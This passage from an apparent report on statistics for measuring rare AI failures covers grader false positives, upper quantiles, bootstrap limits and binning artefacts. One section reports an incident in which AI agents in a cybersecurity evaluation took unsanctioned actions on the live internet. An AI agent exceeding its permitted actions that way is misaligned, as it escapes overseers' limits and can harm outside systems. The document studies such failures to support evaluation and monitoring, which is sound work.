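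The beta-binomial is more useful for predicting how a system will do over many attempts at tasks it has tried only a few times. If a system fails on a task 1% of the time, the chance that 60 attempts all succeed is 55%. Five trials will usually show no failures, so an evaluator who relies on the observed success rate will predict a 100% chance. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, reduce this error by fitting a mixture of one to four beta distributions to all the tasks together. For 104 combinations of model and benchmark with 80 recorded attempts per task, they fitted the mixture to five attempts per task and predicted results over 60. The average error fell from 13.7 to 1.4 percentage points on 3,600 science questions, and from 12.9 to 4.8 on 30 competition mathematics problems.

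The uncertainty is still large when there are few tasks. With 30 problems and five attempts at each, Tironi and colleagues' 95% intervals contained the 80-attempt result for all 20 models but were 25 to 30 points wide. They also found that direct estimates were better once the number of attempts reached the number they wanted to predict. Their benchmarks test reasoning, where failures are common, and 80 attempts are too few to confirm a prediction about a question that a model gets wrong once in 1,000 attempts.

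NIST's guide uses a generalized linear mixed model, which can handle many systems and questions together. It gives each system an ability and each question a difficulty, and converts the two into a probability of success. Keller and colleagues tested the approach on 22 language models and three benchmarks. For accuracy on the wider population of questions, the ordinary standard error across question scores is valid. Running each question several times narrows the interval, and the mixed model narrows it further. For accuracy on the fixed list alone, the same standard error is too large because it includes uncertainty from the choice of questions. NIST notes that the mixed model needs more assumptions than simple averages but offers some ways to check them. With only two or three failing prompts, there would be little data for those checks.

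Mixed models are well established in other fields but, according to NIST, not yet common among AI evaluators. Some recent studies use them. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) adjusts for each prompt across search settings, input types and runs. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares human and AI peer reviews, adjusts for each scientific paper. A paired analysis gave a p-value of 0.046 for the difference in correctness between the top-rated human reviewer and GPT-5.2, while the mixed model gave less than 0.001. The study attributes the lower p-value to greater statistical power. But the model adjusts only for papers being easier or harder overall and assumes that the gap between reviewers is the same on every paper, so part of the apparent precision may come from that assumption.

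Putting the intraclass correlation from a logistic mixed model straight into the design effect is an easy mistake. Software usually reports this correlation on the log-odds scale, where it can be much higher than the correlation between the pass/fail outcomes. At an average failure rate of 0.1%, a correlation of 0.5 on the log-odds scale corresponds to only about 0.02 between outcomes. With 100 samples per prompt, the design effect is then about 3, whereas using 0.5 would give about 50.

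Results can also cluster by scaffold, the software that gives an agent's model tools and turns its output into actions. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 30,859 runs from 22 agent benchmarks with a mixed-effects model. They gave each benchmark a score from 0 to 1 for how reliably it ranks the underlying models. They found that adding even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the score by at most 0.097, because most benchmarks used only two or three scaffolds. Likewise, an evaluator who tests for a rare failure under one scaffold can't use extra tasks to learn how often the model would fail under another.

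Some evaluators adjust the number of samples as results arrive. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch proposes sampling only where estimates are still imprecise, which removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials in an evaluation with 200 items and ten runs of each. For rare failures, the required precision has to be set relative to the failure rate. Ten runs without a failure may be enough to show that a prompt doesn't fail half the time, but they give almost no evidence about whether it fails once in 1,000 runs.

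### Counting actions or counting runs

A single trial can contain several failures, so evaluators also have to decide what to count. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs.

The average is 0.16 actions per run, but only 8.2% of runs were affected. Treating 0.16 as the chance of a run going wrong would overstate that chance almost twofold. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of runs affected is 4.0% to 14.6%. No comparable binomial interval exists for the 19 actions, because one run can contain several actions and one action may lead to the next.

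Even the interval for runs is probably too narrow, because the affected runs were not independent. AISI says the 19 cases came mainly from one sustained line of activity and were not separate incidents, and that some agents used what earlier ones had left behind. The evaluation also deliberately removed some safeguards, so the interval doesn't apply to ordinary use.

The pooled figure also combines models with very different rates. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%, with an interval of 10% to 36%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 1 of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. The overall share therefore depends partly on how many runs each model contributed.

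### Why most flags can be false

Sensitivity is the share of real failures that a grader flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable responses that it does not flag. Suppose a grader has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, and the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. In a million responses, the grader flags 90 of the 100 failures and about 1,000 of the 999,900 acceptable responses. Only about 8% of its flags are real failures, and the flagged rate is 0.109%, about eleven times the true rate.

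False positives also matter for published results when the reported failure rate is very low. OpenAI's monitor rated 34 of GPT-6 Astra's 54,218 coding tasks at severity 3 or higher. A monitor with a false-positive rate of 0.06% would flag about 33 tasks in a set that size even if all of them were acceptable.

If p is the true failure rate, the share of responses that the grader flags, q, is

q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

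Solving for p gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, this is (0.00109 + 0.999 − 1)/0.899, which recovers 1 in 10,000. But the estimate is very sensitive to errors in the specificity. If the evaluator enters 99.9% when the true specificity is 99.89%, the estimate rises to 2.1 in 10,000. If the evaluator enters the same value when the true specificity is 99.91%, the estimate is slightly negative.

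Checking a few thousand responses can't provide that accuracy. Suppose people label 3,000 responses as acceptable and the grader flags none of them. By the rule of three, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.1%, ten times the failure rate being measured. Lowering that upper bound to a tenth of the failure rate would take about 300,000 checked responses. The responses should also come from many prompts, since a grader that wrongly flags one faithful translation of a hateful post will probably flag others like it. If the 3,000 responses came from 30 prompts and ρ was 0.1, they would provide only about as much information as 275 independent checks.

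### Corrections for model graders

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, add an interval to the Rogan–Gladen estimate. Its approximate variance is

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²,

where Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity, n is the number of graded trials, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of acceptable and failing responses that people labelled to check the grader. In a simulation with 1,000 graded responses and 200 labelled ones, the grader accepted 90% of correct answers and rejected 70% of wrong ones. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw score almost never did except at a few values.

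At low failure rates, the specificity term contributes most of the uncertainty. With 99.9% specificity and 3,000 checked acceptable responses, it alone gives a standard error of 0.064 percentage points, more than six times a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

Lee and colleagues also ask when it is better to skip the grader and use the same human labels to estimate the rate directly. On human preference votes from Chatbot Arena, direct labelling was more precise than any of the seven model graders they tried. For the rare failure above, their formula gives the corrected estimate about 12 times the variance of direct labelling, even if the grader scores an unlimited number of responses. A grader corrected this way can only do better than direct labelling if its false-positive rate is lower than the failure rate.

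Testing against a threshold has the same problem. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts a maximum acceptable failure rate into a maximum flagged rate. For a limit of 1 in 10,000 and the grader above, the maximum is 0.109%, but a system that never fails would still have a flagged rate of 0.1%. Even if the grader's error rates were known exactly, that system would need about 810,000 trials to have an 80% chance of passing at 95% confidence. With perfect labels, 30,000 trials without a failure would be enough.

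Another approach is to assume that the grader's error rates fall within a plausible range. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) finds that this assumption reduces variance when human labels are scarce but adds a minor bias. But for rare failures, a mistake of 0.01 percentage points in the assumed false-positive rate can be as large as the failure rate being estimated.

Comparing two models adds the risk that the grader makes different mistakes on each. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, where Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. The table gives the difference estimated with Mistral Large as the grader.

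| Method | Gemma minus Qwen, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grades | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using the same grader error rates across models made the wrong answer worse, and using separate rates for each model left an interval too wide to use. Prediction-powered inference starts from the accuracy in a human-labelled sample of each model's own responses and adjusts it using the grader's scores on the rest. It correctly identified the direction of the difference between models but overstated its size. It also helps little with a failure that occurs once in 10,000 responses, because a random sample of 1,000 labelled responses would usually contain no failures.

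Fiedler recommends checking Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) before trusting any correction. J was only 0.09 for Gemma on these questions. A low J is a good warning, but a high J is not enough to trust a correction when failures are rare. For example, the grader whose flags are 92% false has a J of 0.899.

### When people review every flag

The simplest remedy for false positives is to have people read all the flagged responses. In an evaluation of 50,000 trials, the example grader would flag about 55 responses, of which four or five would be real failures. Reading all the flagged responses takes far less work than checking 300,000 acceptable ones, and if the reviewers are accurate, the grader's specificity no longer matters.

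Reviewing every flag is enough to show that a failure occurs and to give a minimum count. It is also enough to estimate the rate if the grader misses almost no failures, for example when the grader is a program that records every deleted file and the failure is deleting a protected one. Evaluators can also use it to compare two versions if the grader catches the same share of failures from each, although Fiedler's results show that they shouldn't assume this.

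Reviewers who read only the flagged responses can't find the failures that the grader missed. In a million responses, the example grader misses ten failures among almost 999,000 unflagged responses. A reviewer who read a random 3,000 of those would probably find none, and the upper bound on the share of missed failures would again be 0.1%.

Evaluators can instead estimate sensitivity by giving the grader known failures mixed in with ordinary responses. If it catches 18 of 20, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for its sensitivity is 68% to 99%. After n independent trials with no confirmed failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/n divided by the sensitivity. That gives 3.3/n at the observed sensitivity of 90% and 4.4/n at the lower limit of 68%. Using the lower limit accounts for the uncertainty from testing the grader on only 20 failures, but it reduces the combined confidence from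 95% to 92.5%. The correction also assumes that the grader catches natural failures as often as planted ones, which is doubtful if the evaluator planted only obvious examples.

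## Estimating an upper quantile or a worst case

A failure rate counts every failure equally, whether an agent deletes one file or ten thousand. To describe how bad outcomes get, an evaluator has to estimate an upper quantile of the severity scores, which is even harder to do from a small sample than estimating a rate. While an estimated rate can be too high or too low, a quantile read off a small sample is usually too low, because it can't exceed the worst outcome observed, and that outcome is usually milder than the true quantile.

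### The largest of n observations

If an evaluator sorts n severity scores from lowest to highest, the kth score is the kth order statistic and the nth is the sample maximum.

If scores are continuous, one trial falls below the true p-quantile with probability p, so the maximum of n independent trials falls below it with probability p^n. For the 99.9% quantile, that probability is 95% with 50 trials (0.999^50) and 61% with 500. With fewer than about 693 trials (ln 0.5 / ln 0.999), the maximum is more likely than not to underestimate that quantile.

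The size of the error depends on the tail of the distribution. In an exponential distribution with mean 1, the share of outcomes above x is e^(−x), so the 99.9% quantile is ln 1000, or 6.91. The mean maximum of n draws is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. If n machines start together and run for times drawn from this distribution, the first stops after 1/n on average. How long a machine has already run doesn't affect how much longer it will run, so the second stops 1/(n − 1) later on average, and so on until the last machine, which runs for another 1 on average after the others have stopped. With 50 draws the sum is 4.50, 35% below the true quantile.

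The table compares this case with a uniform distribution, which has no tail, and with two Pareto distributions, in which the share of outcomes above x is x^(−α) for x above 1. A smaller shape parameter α means a heavier tail.

| Distribution of severity | True 99.9% quantile | Mean maximum of 50 | Median maximum of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.999 | 0.980 | 0.986 |
| Exponential | 6.91 | 4.50 | 4.29 |
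| Pareto, α = 3 | 10.0 | 5.00 | 4.17 |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 31.6 | 12.6 | 8.5 |

In every row, the maximum has the same 95% chance of being too low. But the mean shortfall grows from 2% in the first row to 60% in the last, and for the heaviest tail the median maximum is about a quarter of the true quantile. A few very large maxima raise the mean, but most evaluations don't contain one.

The maximum doesn't converge to the 99.9% quantile either, because the worst outcome tends to get worse as trials accumulate. With 5,000 exponential draws, the mean of the maximum is 9.09, while the 99.9% quantile is 6.91.

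The worst test result is a poor prediction of the worst outcome in deployment. If n test trials and N later uses are independent draws from the same distribution, each of the n + N outcomes is equally likely to be the worst, so the chance that the worst one occurs in deployment is N/(n + N). With 1,000 test trials and a million later uses, that chance is 99.9%, whatever the distribution. How much worse the worst deployment outcome will be depends on the distribution's tail. As the number of draws increases from 1,000 to a million, the mean maximum rises from 7.5 to 14.4 for the exponential distribution and from 13.5 to 135 for the Pareto with α = 3.

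### What software returns

A plotting position is the cumulative probability that a rule assigns to each ranked value. Engineers originally used plotting positions to place observations on a probability chart. The simplest rule assigns k/n to the kth smallest of n values. It gives the maximum a probability of 100%, which implies that no larger value is possible. Another common rule assigns k/(n + 1). For any continuous distribution, this is the average share of the true distribution that lies below the kth value. By that rule, the largest of 50 scores estimates the 98% quantile, well below the 99.9% quantile.

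Software that calculates quantiles applies such rules in reverse. It turns the requested probability into a position in the sorted list and, if the position falls between two values, usually interpolates. Suppose that in 20 agent runs the worst deletes 120 files and the second-worst deletes 40. Three common rules give these results:

| Rule | Position in the sorted list | 95% quantile | 99.9% quantile |
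|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score with at least a share p of the sample at or below it | np, rounded up | 40 | 120 |
| Default in R and NumPy | (n − 1)p + 1 | 44 | 118.5 |
| Based on k/(n + 1) | (n + 1)p | 116 | 120 |

The 95% quantile varies almost threefold with the choice of rule, so a report should name the rule. The 99.9% results agree closely only because every rule gives either an observed score or a weighted average of two neighbouring scores, and neither can exceed the sample maximum. The (n + 1)p rule puts the 99.9% quantile at position 20.98 in a list of 20. Many programs then return the maximum without a warning, while Excel's PERCENTILE.EXC function returns an error, which is more informative.

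*Quantifying and Correcting the Bias in Estimated Risk Measures* (2007) measures the bias of several rules by simulation. Kim and Hardy drew 20,000 samples from each of three models of insurance losses. Two model the cost of a put option, a contract that pays out when a share price falls, so the loss has an upper limit. The third is a heavier-tailed Pareto distribution with α = 5. The table gives the average error in the 99% quantile as a percentage of the true value. The lower rule is the one in the first row of the previous table, and the upper rule takes the next higher score. The interpolated rule uses position (n + 1/3)p + 1/3, which makes overestimates and underestimates about equally likely.

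| Rule | Trials | Option, lognormal prices | Option, prices with calm and turbulent periods | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 200 | −7.6% | −6.1% | −5.9% |
| Lower | 1,000 | −1.6% | −1.3% | −1.4% |
| Upper | 200 | +4.7% | +3.5% | +11.9% |
| Upper | 1,000 | +1.0% | +0.7% | +2.0% |
| Interpolated | 200 | +0.6% | +0.3% | +5.9% |
| Interpolated | 1,000 | +0.1% | +0.1% | +0.9% |

Whether the estimate tends to be too high or too low depends on the rule, while the tail affects the size of the bias. With 200 trials, the lower rule takes the third-largest score and the upper rule takes the second-largest. The third-largest score is below the true 99% quantile in 68% of samples, and the second-largest is below it in 40%. These percentages follow from the binomial distribution and are the same for any tail. The interpolated rule has a positive average error on the Pareto data because its overestimates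 are larger than its underestimates.

Scatter is a bigger problem than bias in these simulations. The standard deviation of the interpolated estimate is 13% to 26% of the true value with 200 trials, and 6% to 11% with 1,000. The 99% quantile is also fairly easy to estimate, since a sample of 200 contains on average two scores above it, compared with 0.2 above the 99.9% quantile.

Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Kaji (2017), in *Extremal Quantile Regression*, warn that sample quantiles can be very inaccurate when fewer than one observation is expected beyond them. For the 99.9% quantile, this applies to evaluations with fewer than 1,000 trials. They suggest treating the estimate as normally distributed only when at least 30 observations are expected beyond the quantile, which requires 30,000 trials. Very heavy tails may require more. In their simulations with a Cauchy distribution, whose tails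 are so heavy that it has no mean, even with 40 observations beyond the quantile the normal approximation was noticeably worse than one based on extreme value theory.

An estimate above the largest observed value requires an assumption about the tail, and one way to make that assumption is to fit a tail model. However, *Tail models and the statistical limit of accuracy in risk assessment* (Hoffmann and Börner, 2019) finds that such models tend to overestimate high quantiles in small samples.

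### An upper bound for any distribution

An evaluator who can't estimate a quantile well may still be able to bound it. All n trials fall below the p-quantile of severity with probability p^n, so the highest observed severity is at or above that quantile with probability 1 − p^n. If p^n is at most 5%, the highest observed severity is a 95% upper confidence bound on the quantile. This works for any distribution of severity, as long as the trials are independent.

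The required number of trials is ln 0.05 / ln p, rounded up, or roughly 3/(1 − p). This is the rule of three again, with a score above the quantile counted as a failure.

| Quantile | Trials before the maximum is more likely than not above it | Trials for the maximum to be a 95% bound | Trials for the second-largest score to be a 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14 | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 69 | 299 | 473 |
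| 99.9% | 693 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

With fewer than 2,995 trials, no method can guarantee a finite 95% upper bound on the 99.9% quantile without an assumption about the tail. The sample may contain none of the worst 0.1% of outcomes, and the observed scores don't limit how bad those outcomes could be. If the scale has a maximum score, that score is always a valid bound, but it isn't useful.

A smaller evaluation can still bound a less extreme quantile. With 500 trials, the sample maximum is a 95% upper bound for the 99.4% quantile, because 0.05^(1/500) is 0.994. With 50 trials, it bounds the 94.2% quantile. It is better to report a quantile the sample can support than a "99.9% quantile" from 500 trials, which is just the sample maximum.

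In a larger evaluation, the upper bound can be a loss below the maximum. In the earlier example of 10,000 agent tasks, the observed 99.9% quantile was 400 deleted files. The number of tasks above the true quantile follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 10, and has a 97% chance of being at least five. The fifth-worst loss is therefore a 95% upper bound on the true quantile. The sixth-worst is not, because the chance of at least six is only 93%.

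Repeated prompts weaken these bounds, as they do bounds on a failure rate. Suppose 3,000 responces come from 60 prompts with 50 samples each, and severity depends almost entirely on the prompt. The evaluator then has about 60 independent trials, so the highest observed severity can bound the 95% quantile but not the 99.9% quantile.

A single grading error can also set the maximum. Checking the highest scores by hand won't reveal trials that the grader wrongly scored low, just as checking flagged failures won't reveal the failures it missed.

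### The mean of the worst outcomes

A quantile doesn't measure how severe the outcomes beyond it are. Two agents could both have a 99.9% quantile of 400 deleted files, even if one deletes an average of 500 files in its worst 0.1% of runs and the other deletes 50,000. Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance also called expected shortfall or tail value at risk, is the mean severity of that worst share. The usual estimate at the 99.9% level is the average of the worst ten scores in 10,000 trials, or the single worst score in 1,000. Troop, Godin and Yu (2021) point out in *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* that this estimate becomes volatile at extreme levels because a small sample has so few of these scores.

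The sample mean of the worst outcomes underestimates the conditional value at risk on average, for any continuous distribution with a finite tail mean. The conditional value at risk is the smallest value, over all thresholds t, of t plus the mean excess over t divided by 1 − p, where outcomes below t count as zero excess. This sum is smallest when t is the true p-quantile. The usual estimate is the smallest value of the same sum calculated from the sample. It can't be higher than the sample's sum at the true p-quantile, which averages to the conditional value at risk, and it is usually lower.

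Gribkova, Su and Wang (2026), in *Asymptotic Expansion and Bounds for the Bias of Empirical Tail Value-at-Risk*, derive an approximation for this bias:

−p / (2n × f(q)),

where q is the true p-quantile and f(q) is the probability density there, a measure of how closely outcomes crowd around q. Heavier tails usually spread outcomes more thinly at high quantiles, which makes the bias larger. Doubling the number of trials halves it. For data from Pareto distributions, the formula closely matched the exact bias at the 95% level, with a small visible gap at 100 trials. It was less reliable when they had to estimate the density from the sample, as an evaluator would.

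The true mean of the worst 0.1% of outcomes is 7.91 for the exponential distribution and 15 for the Pareto with α = 3. With 50 trials, the estimate is the largest observed outcome, which is on average 43% too low for the exponential and 67% too low for the Pareto. The average shortfalls are 5% and 10% with 1,000 trials, and about 0.6% and 1.1% with 10,000.

Bias is small when a sample has plenty of tail data. Gribkova and colleagues studied 2,167 Danish fire insurance losses, about 108 of which lie above the 95% quantile. They estimated the mean of the worst 5% at about 24 million kroner, with a bias of about −0.1 million. That bias is roughly 0.4% of the estimate, although the paper reports it as less than 0.05%.

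Kim and Hardy found the same pattern in their simulations. With 200 trials, the estimated mean of the worst 5% was 1.3% to 2.7% too low, and with 1,000 trials it was at most 0.5% too low. When they averaged only the worst 1% of 200 trials, which is two scores, the estimate was 4% to 6% too low. As with quantiles, scatter was much larger than bias. The standard deviation was 13% to 18% for the worst 5% of 200 trials.

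*A Note on Nonparametric Estimation of the CTE* (2009) proves that without assumptions about the distribution, no unbiased estimator of the tail mean exists, so no correction removes the bias in every case. When the tail is very heavy, as in a Pareto distribution with α of 1 or less, the true mean of the worst outcomes is infinite. The sample average is still always finite, and a reader can't tell from it that anything is wrong.

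### Why the bootstrap fails near the maximum

The ordinary bootstrap resamples individual trials instead of whole prompts. It works well for an average, but no resample can contain a score higher than the observed maximum, and with 50 trials about 64% of resamples include that maximum. A bootstrap interval for the 99.9% quantile therefore ends at or below the observed maximum, and it misses the true quantile whenever that maximum is below it. A nominal 95% interval from 50 trials contains the true quantile at most 5% of the time. With 500 trials, the limit is 39%.

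Chernozhukov and colleagues cite a 1981 result by Bickel and Freedman that the ordinary bootstrap is inconsistent for extreme quantiles. Collecting more trials doesn't help if the evaluator also moves to a rarer quantile, so that only a few observations ever lie beyond it. For a fixed quantile, the problem fades as trials accumulate. With 100,000 trials, about 100 scores exceed the 99.9% quantile, and resampling them is reasonable.

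Using the bootstrap to correct bias can also make the bias worse. The usual correction compares the average resampled estimate with the original one and subtracts the difference. Since a resampled maximum can never be higher than the original, this correction always raises the maximum, even when it is already too high. Kim and Hardy saw a similar problem with the 99% quantile. On the lognormal option data with 200 trials, the correction increased the upper rule's bias from 4.7% to about 7.5%. It also increased the total error, which combines bias and scatter, for every rule and distribution they applied it to. They advise against it for tail quantiles. For the mean of the worst 5%, the same correction removed nearly all the bias but slightly increased the total error.

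Chernozhukov and colleagues describe two replacements. One simulates new samples from a distribution with the estimated tail heaviness, so simulated scores can exceed the observed maximum. The other draws smaller subsamples and studies a less extreme quantile in each, chosen so that the expected number of scores beyond it is the same as in the full sample. Both assume that the tail approximately follows a power law, which 50 trials can't confirm.

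### Coarse severity scales

Many AI evaluations score severity on a short scale, such as the 0-to-4 scale that OpenAI's monitor uses for coding tasks. Most trials then tie with many others, and one event can move a quantile by a whole level. Suppose 10,000 tasks include exactly ten at level 3, none at level 4, and many at level 2. In ascending order, the 9,990th score is 2 and the next is 3. The default rule in R and NumPy gives a 99.9% quantile of 2.001, while the (n + 1)p rule gives 2.999. Neither is a level on the scale. A rule without interpolation would give 2, but an eleventh task at level 3 would change that to 3. If the true rate of level 3 were exactly 0.1%, this rule would give level 2 in about 58% of such evaluations and level 3 in the other 42%.

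The distribution-free bound remains valid with ties, but it may provide little information about the events that matter most. The highest severity among GPT-6 Astra's 54,218 coding tasks was level 3. If the tasks are independent and the monitor's scores are correct, level 3 is a 95% upper bound for the 99.9945% quantile. The earlier upper bound of 0.0055% on the rate of level 4 is a clearer way to report the same result. When a severity scale has few levels, the rate at or above each level, with an upper bound, is more useful than any quantile.

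A mean of the worst scores is also hard to interpret on such a scale. It treats the step from level 3 to level 4 as equal to the step from 0 to 1, although level 4 might represent a thousand times as much harm.

### A published quantile without a count

Developers seldom publish upper quantiles of AI behavior, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports the 99.9% quantile of turn duration for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9% quantile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A long turn isn't a failure, but estimating an upper quantile of turn duration raises the same statistical questions as estimating one of severity.

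The post gives neither the number of turns behind the 99.9% figure nor an interval around it. It gives sample sizes for other results, including 500,000 sessions for a comparison of how often Claude asks questions and users interrupt it, and 998,481 tool calls for an analysis of risk. The quantile covers all interactive use of Claude Code, so it has no sampling error as a description of the turns that took place. But to treat the increase as evidence of a lasting change in how people use the agent, a reader needs to know the number of turns. Only about ten turns a day would lie beyond the quantile if there were ten thousand in total, compared with a thousand if there were a million. Anthropic analysed millions of interactions across the study, so small-sample bias is probably minor. The plotted values are seven-day rolling averages, which smooth out daily noise but would not remove any bias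 in the daily values.

A change in the mix of users could matter more. Turn durations at this quantile fell somewhat after mid-January, and Anthropic suggests that one reason may be that the user base doubled between January and mid-February. A larger and more varied group of users can lower an upper quantile even if the agent behaves the same as before on any given task.

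## How splitting results into bins creates a false decline

A large sample tends to contain a worse outcome than a small one, even when both come from the same system. This is a problem when an evaluator sorts trials by a covariate, because the bins rarely hold equal numbers of trials. Most suites have few long agent tasks because these cost more to write and run than short ones, and a chart of incidents by month usually ends with an incomplete month. A false decline is a fall in observed extremes or failure rates across bins that is caused by shrinking sample size rather than by the system, and it can hide a real increase.

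### A constructed example with four bins

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent attempts tasks grouped into four bins by length, and a grader scores the severity of each outcome. Within each bin, severity follows an exponential distribution. Its mean, or scale, rises by 20% from one bin to the next, while the number of trials falls by a factor of five.

| Task length | Trials | Mean severity | True 99.9% quantile | Median worst score observed | Median worst score if the mean stayed at 1 |
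|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 minutes | 2,000 | 1 | 6.91 | 7.97 | 7.97 |
| 10 minutes to 1 hour | 400 | 1.2 | 8.29 | 7.63 | 6.36 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 80 | 1.44 | 9.95 | 6.84 | 4.75 |
| Over 4 hours | 16 | 1.728 | 11.94 | 5.46 | 3.16 |

The true 99.9% quantile rises by 73% from the first bin to the last, but the median worst score falls by 31%. In about 84% of such evaluations, the worst outcome among the 16 longest tasks would be milder than the worst among the 2,000 shortest. An evaluator who looked only at the worst scores would usually miss the rise in risk and conclude that the agent is safest on the longest tasks.

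All n trials in a bin have a 50% chance of scoring below the median worst score. With 2,000 trials that median is the 99.97% quantile, and with 16 it is only the 95.8% quantile, so comparing the two bins' worst scores compares different quantiles. Each fivefold cut in trials lowers the typical worst score by about 1.6 times the mean severity (ln 5 ≈ 1.61), and a 20% rise in the mean is too small to make up for that. The longest tasks would have to be about 2.5 times as severe as the shortest for the typical worst scores in the two bins to match.

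Quantile software does not solve the problem. The default rule in R and NumPy would give median estimates of the 99.9% quantile of about 6.6, 7.2, 6.8 and 5.4. The estimates fall after the second bin because the two thinnest bins hold too few trials to reach the quantile, but an evaluator could wrongly conclude that severity peaks at tasks of medium length.

The same effect can create a false increase. If a product's use grows tenfold in a year and severity stays exponentially distributed with a mean of 1, the typical worst outcome rises by 2.3 even though the system hasn't changed.

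### Failure rates in the same bins

Suppose the evaluator counts failures instead, and the agent fails on 0.5% of tasks whatever their length. The four bins would contain 10, 2, 0.4 and 0.08 failures on average. The chance of seeing no failures is close to zero in the first bin, 13% in the second, 67% in the third and 92% in the fourth. The evaluator would therefore typically report about 0.5% for the two shorter bins and 0% for the two longer ones.

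In about one evaluation in 13, a failure occurs among the 16 longest tasks, and the measured rate for those tasks is at least 6.25%. These overestimates balance the zeros from the other evaluations on average, but any single evaluation will probably show a decline.

Binning can hide a real increase in the same way. If the failure rates were 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 4% from the shortest tasks to the longest, 52% of evaluations would still find no failures in 16 trials of the longest tasks. The 95% upper confidence bound reveals the problem. It is 17% after no failures in 16 trials, so the result is compatible with a failure rate more than 30 times that of the shortest tasks.

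### Why the smallest bins have the highest rates too

When results are split into many small bins, some bins will show high failure rates by chance. Suppose an evaluator tests the agent in one common language with 2,000 trials and in 50 less common languages with 16 trials each, and the true failure rate is 0.5% in every language. On average, about 46 of the less common languages will show no failures, and about four will show at least one, which is a rate of 6.25% or more. The common language will show about 0.5%, give or take 0.16 percentage points. A ranking by failure rate would put less common languages at both ends, so the agent could seem either better or worse in them than in the common language, depending on which end someone read.

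*The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) collects cases in which people made this mistake. The equation, which Abraham de Moivre derived in 1730, gives the standard deviation of an average of n observations as σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single observation. An average from 16 trials therefore varies about 11 times as much as an average from 2,000.

One of Wainer's examples is a map of kidney cancer in US counties. The counties with the lowest rates and those with the highest are both mostly rural, lie in the Midwest, South and West, and are often next to each other, so the map doesn't show that clean country living protects people. Both groups have small populations. In a county of 100 people, no cancer deaths puts the county in the lowest group, while a single death puts it among the highest. When Wainer plots the rates against population, they range from 0 to 20 per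 100,000 in the smallest counties and settle at about 5 in the largest.

Schools show the same pattern. Wainer and Harris Zwerling examined fifth-grade test scores at 1,662 schools in Pennsylvania. Six of the 50 best-scoring schools were among the 50 smallest (3%), four times as many as expected if size made no difference. Nine of the 50 worst-scoring schools were also among the 50 smallest, and the line relating average score to enrolment was almost flat. Gelman (2005) published Alex Tabarrok's description of a similar case in North Carolina. The smallest tenth of schools won the state's top honours for improvement 27% of the time, against about 1% for the largest tenth, and the worst schools also came from the smallest tenth.

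This pattern can occur alongside a real effect. Among eleventh-grade students in Pennsylvania, small schools again appeared at both extremes, but average scores rose significantly with enrolment. Wainer suggests that larger high schools can offer a broader curriculum and more specialised teachers.

Bin size affects worst scores differently from averages such as failure rates. A small bin can have the highest failure rate through bad luck, but its worst score is usually mild because a severe score is less likely to appear in a few samples. Small bins at both ends of a ranking are therefore a useful warning sign when bins are ranked by failure rate, but a poor one when they are ranked by worst score.

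### A dispute about heavy rain

Climate researchers have debated in detail whether an apparent decline in heavy rainfall at high temperatures is false. Warmer air can hold more water vapour, about 7% more per degree at 0 °C and 6% more at 20 °C (Clausius–Clapeyron scaling), so the heaviest rainfall should become more intense as temperature rises. Many studies found that it does, but only up to somewhere between 15 and 20 °C. Above that, the high quantiles of hourly rainfall level off or fall.

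Boessenkool, Bürger and Heistermann (2017), in *Effects of sample size on estimation of rainfall extremes at high temperatures*, asked whether small samples could cause the fall in estimated extremes. Rain is less frequent at high temperatures, and much of it comes from small convective storms (showers that form in rising warm air), which can miss the rain gauges. The hottest bins therefore hold few observations.

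They used hourly records from 142 German weather stations, most of them about 20 years long, and left out hours with less than 0.5 mm of rain. They sorted the remaining hours into 2-degree bins by the average dew point over the five hours before the rain. The dew point is the temperature at which the air would become saturated. Within each bin they estimated the 99.9% quantile in two ways. The empirical estimate used the interpolation rule that had the smallest average errors in Kim and Hardy's insurance simulations. The parametric estimate came from a tail model fitted to the top 10% of values.

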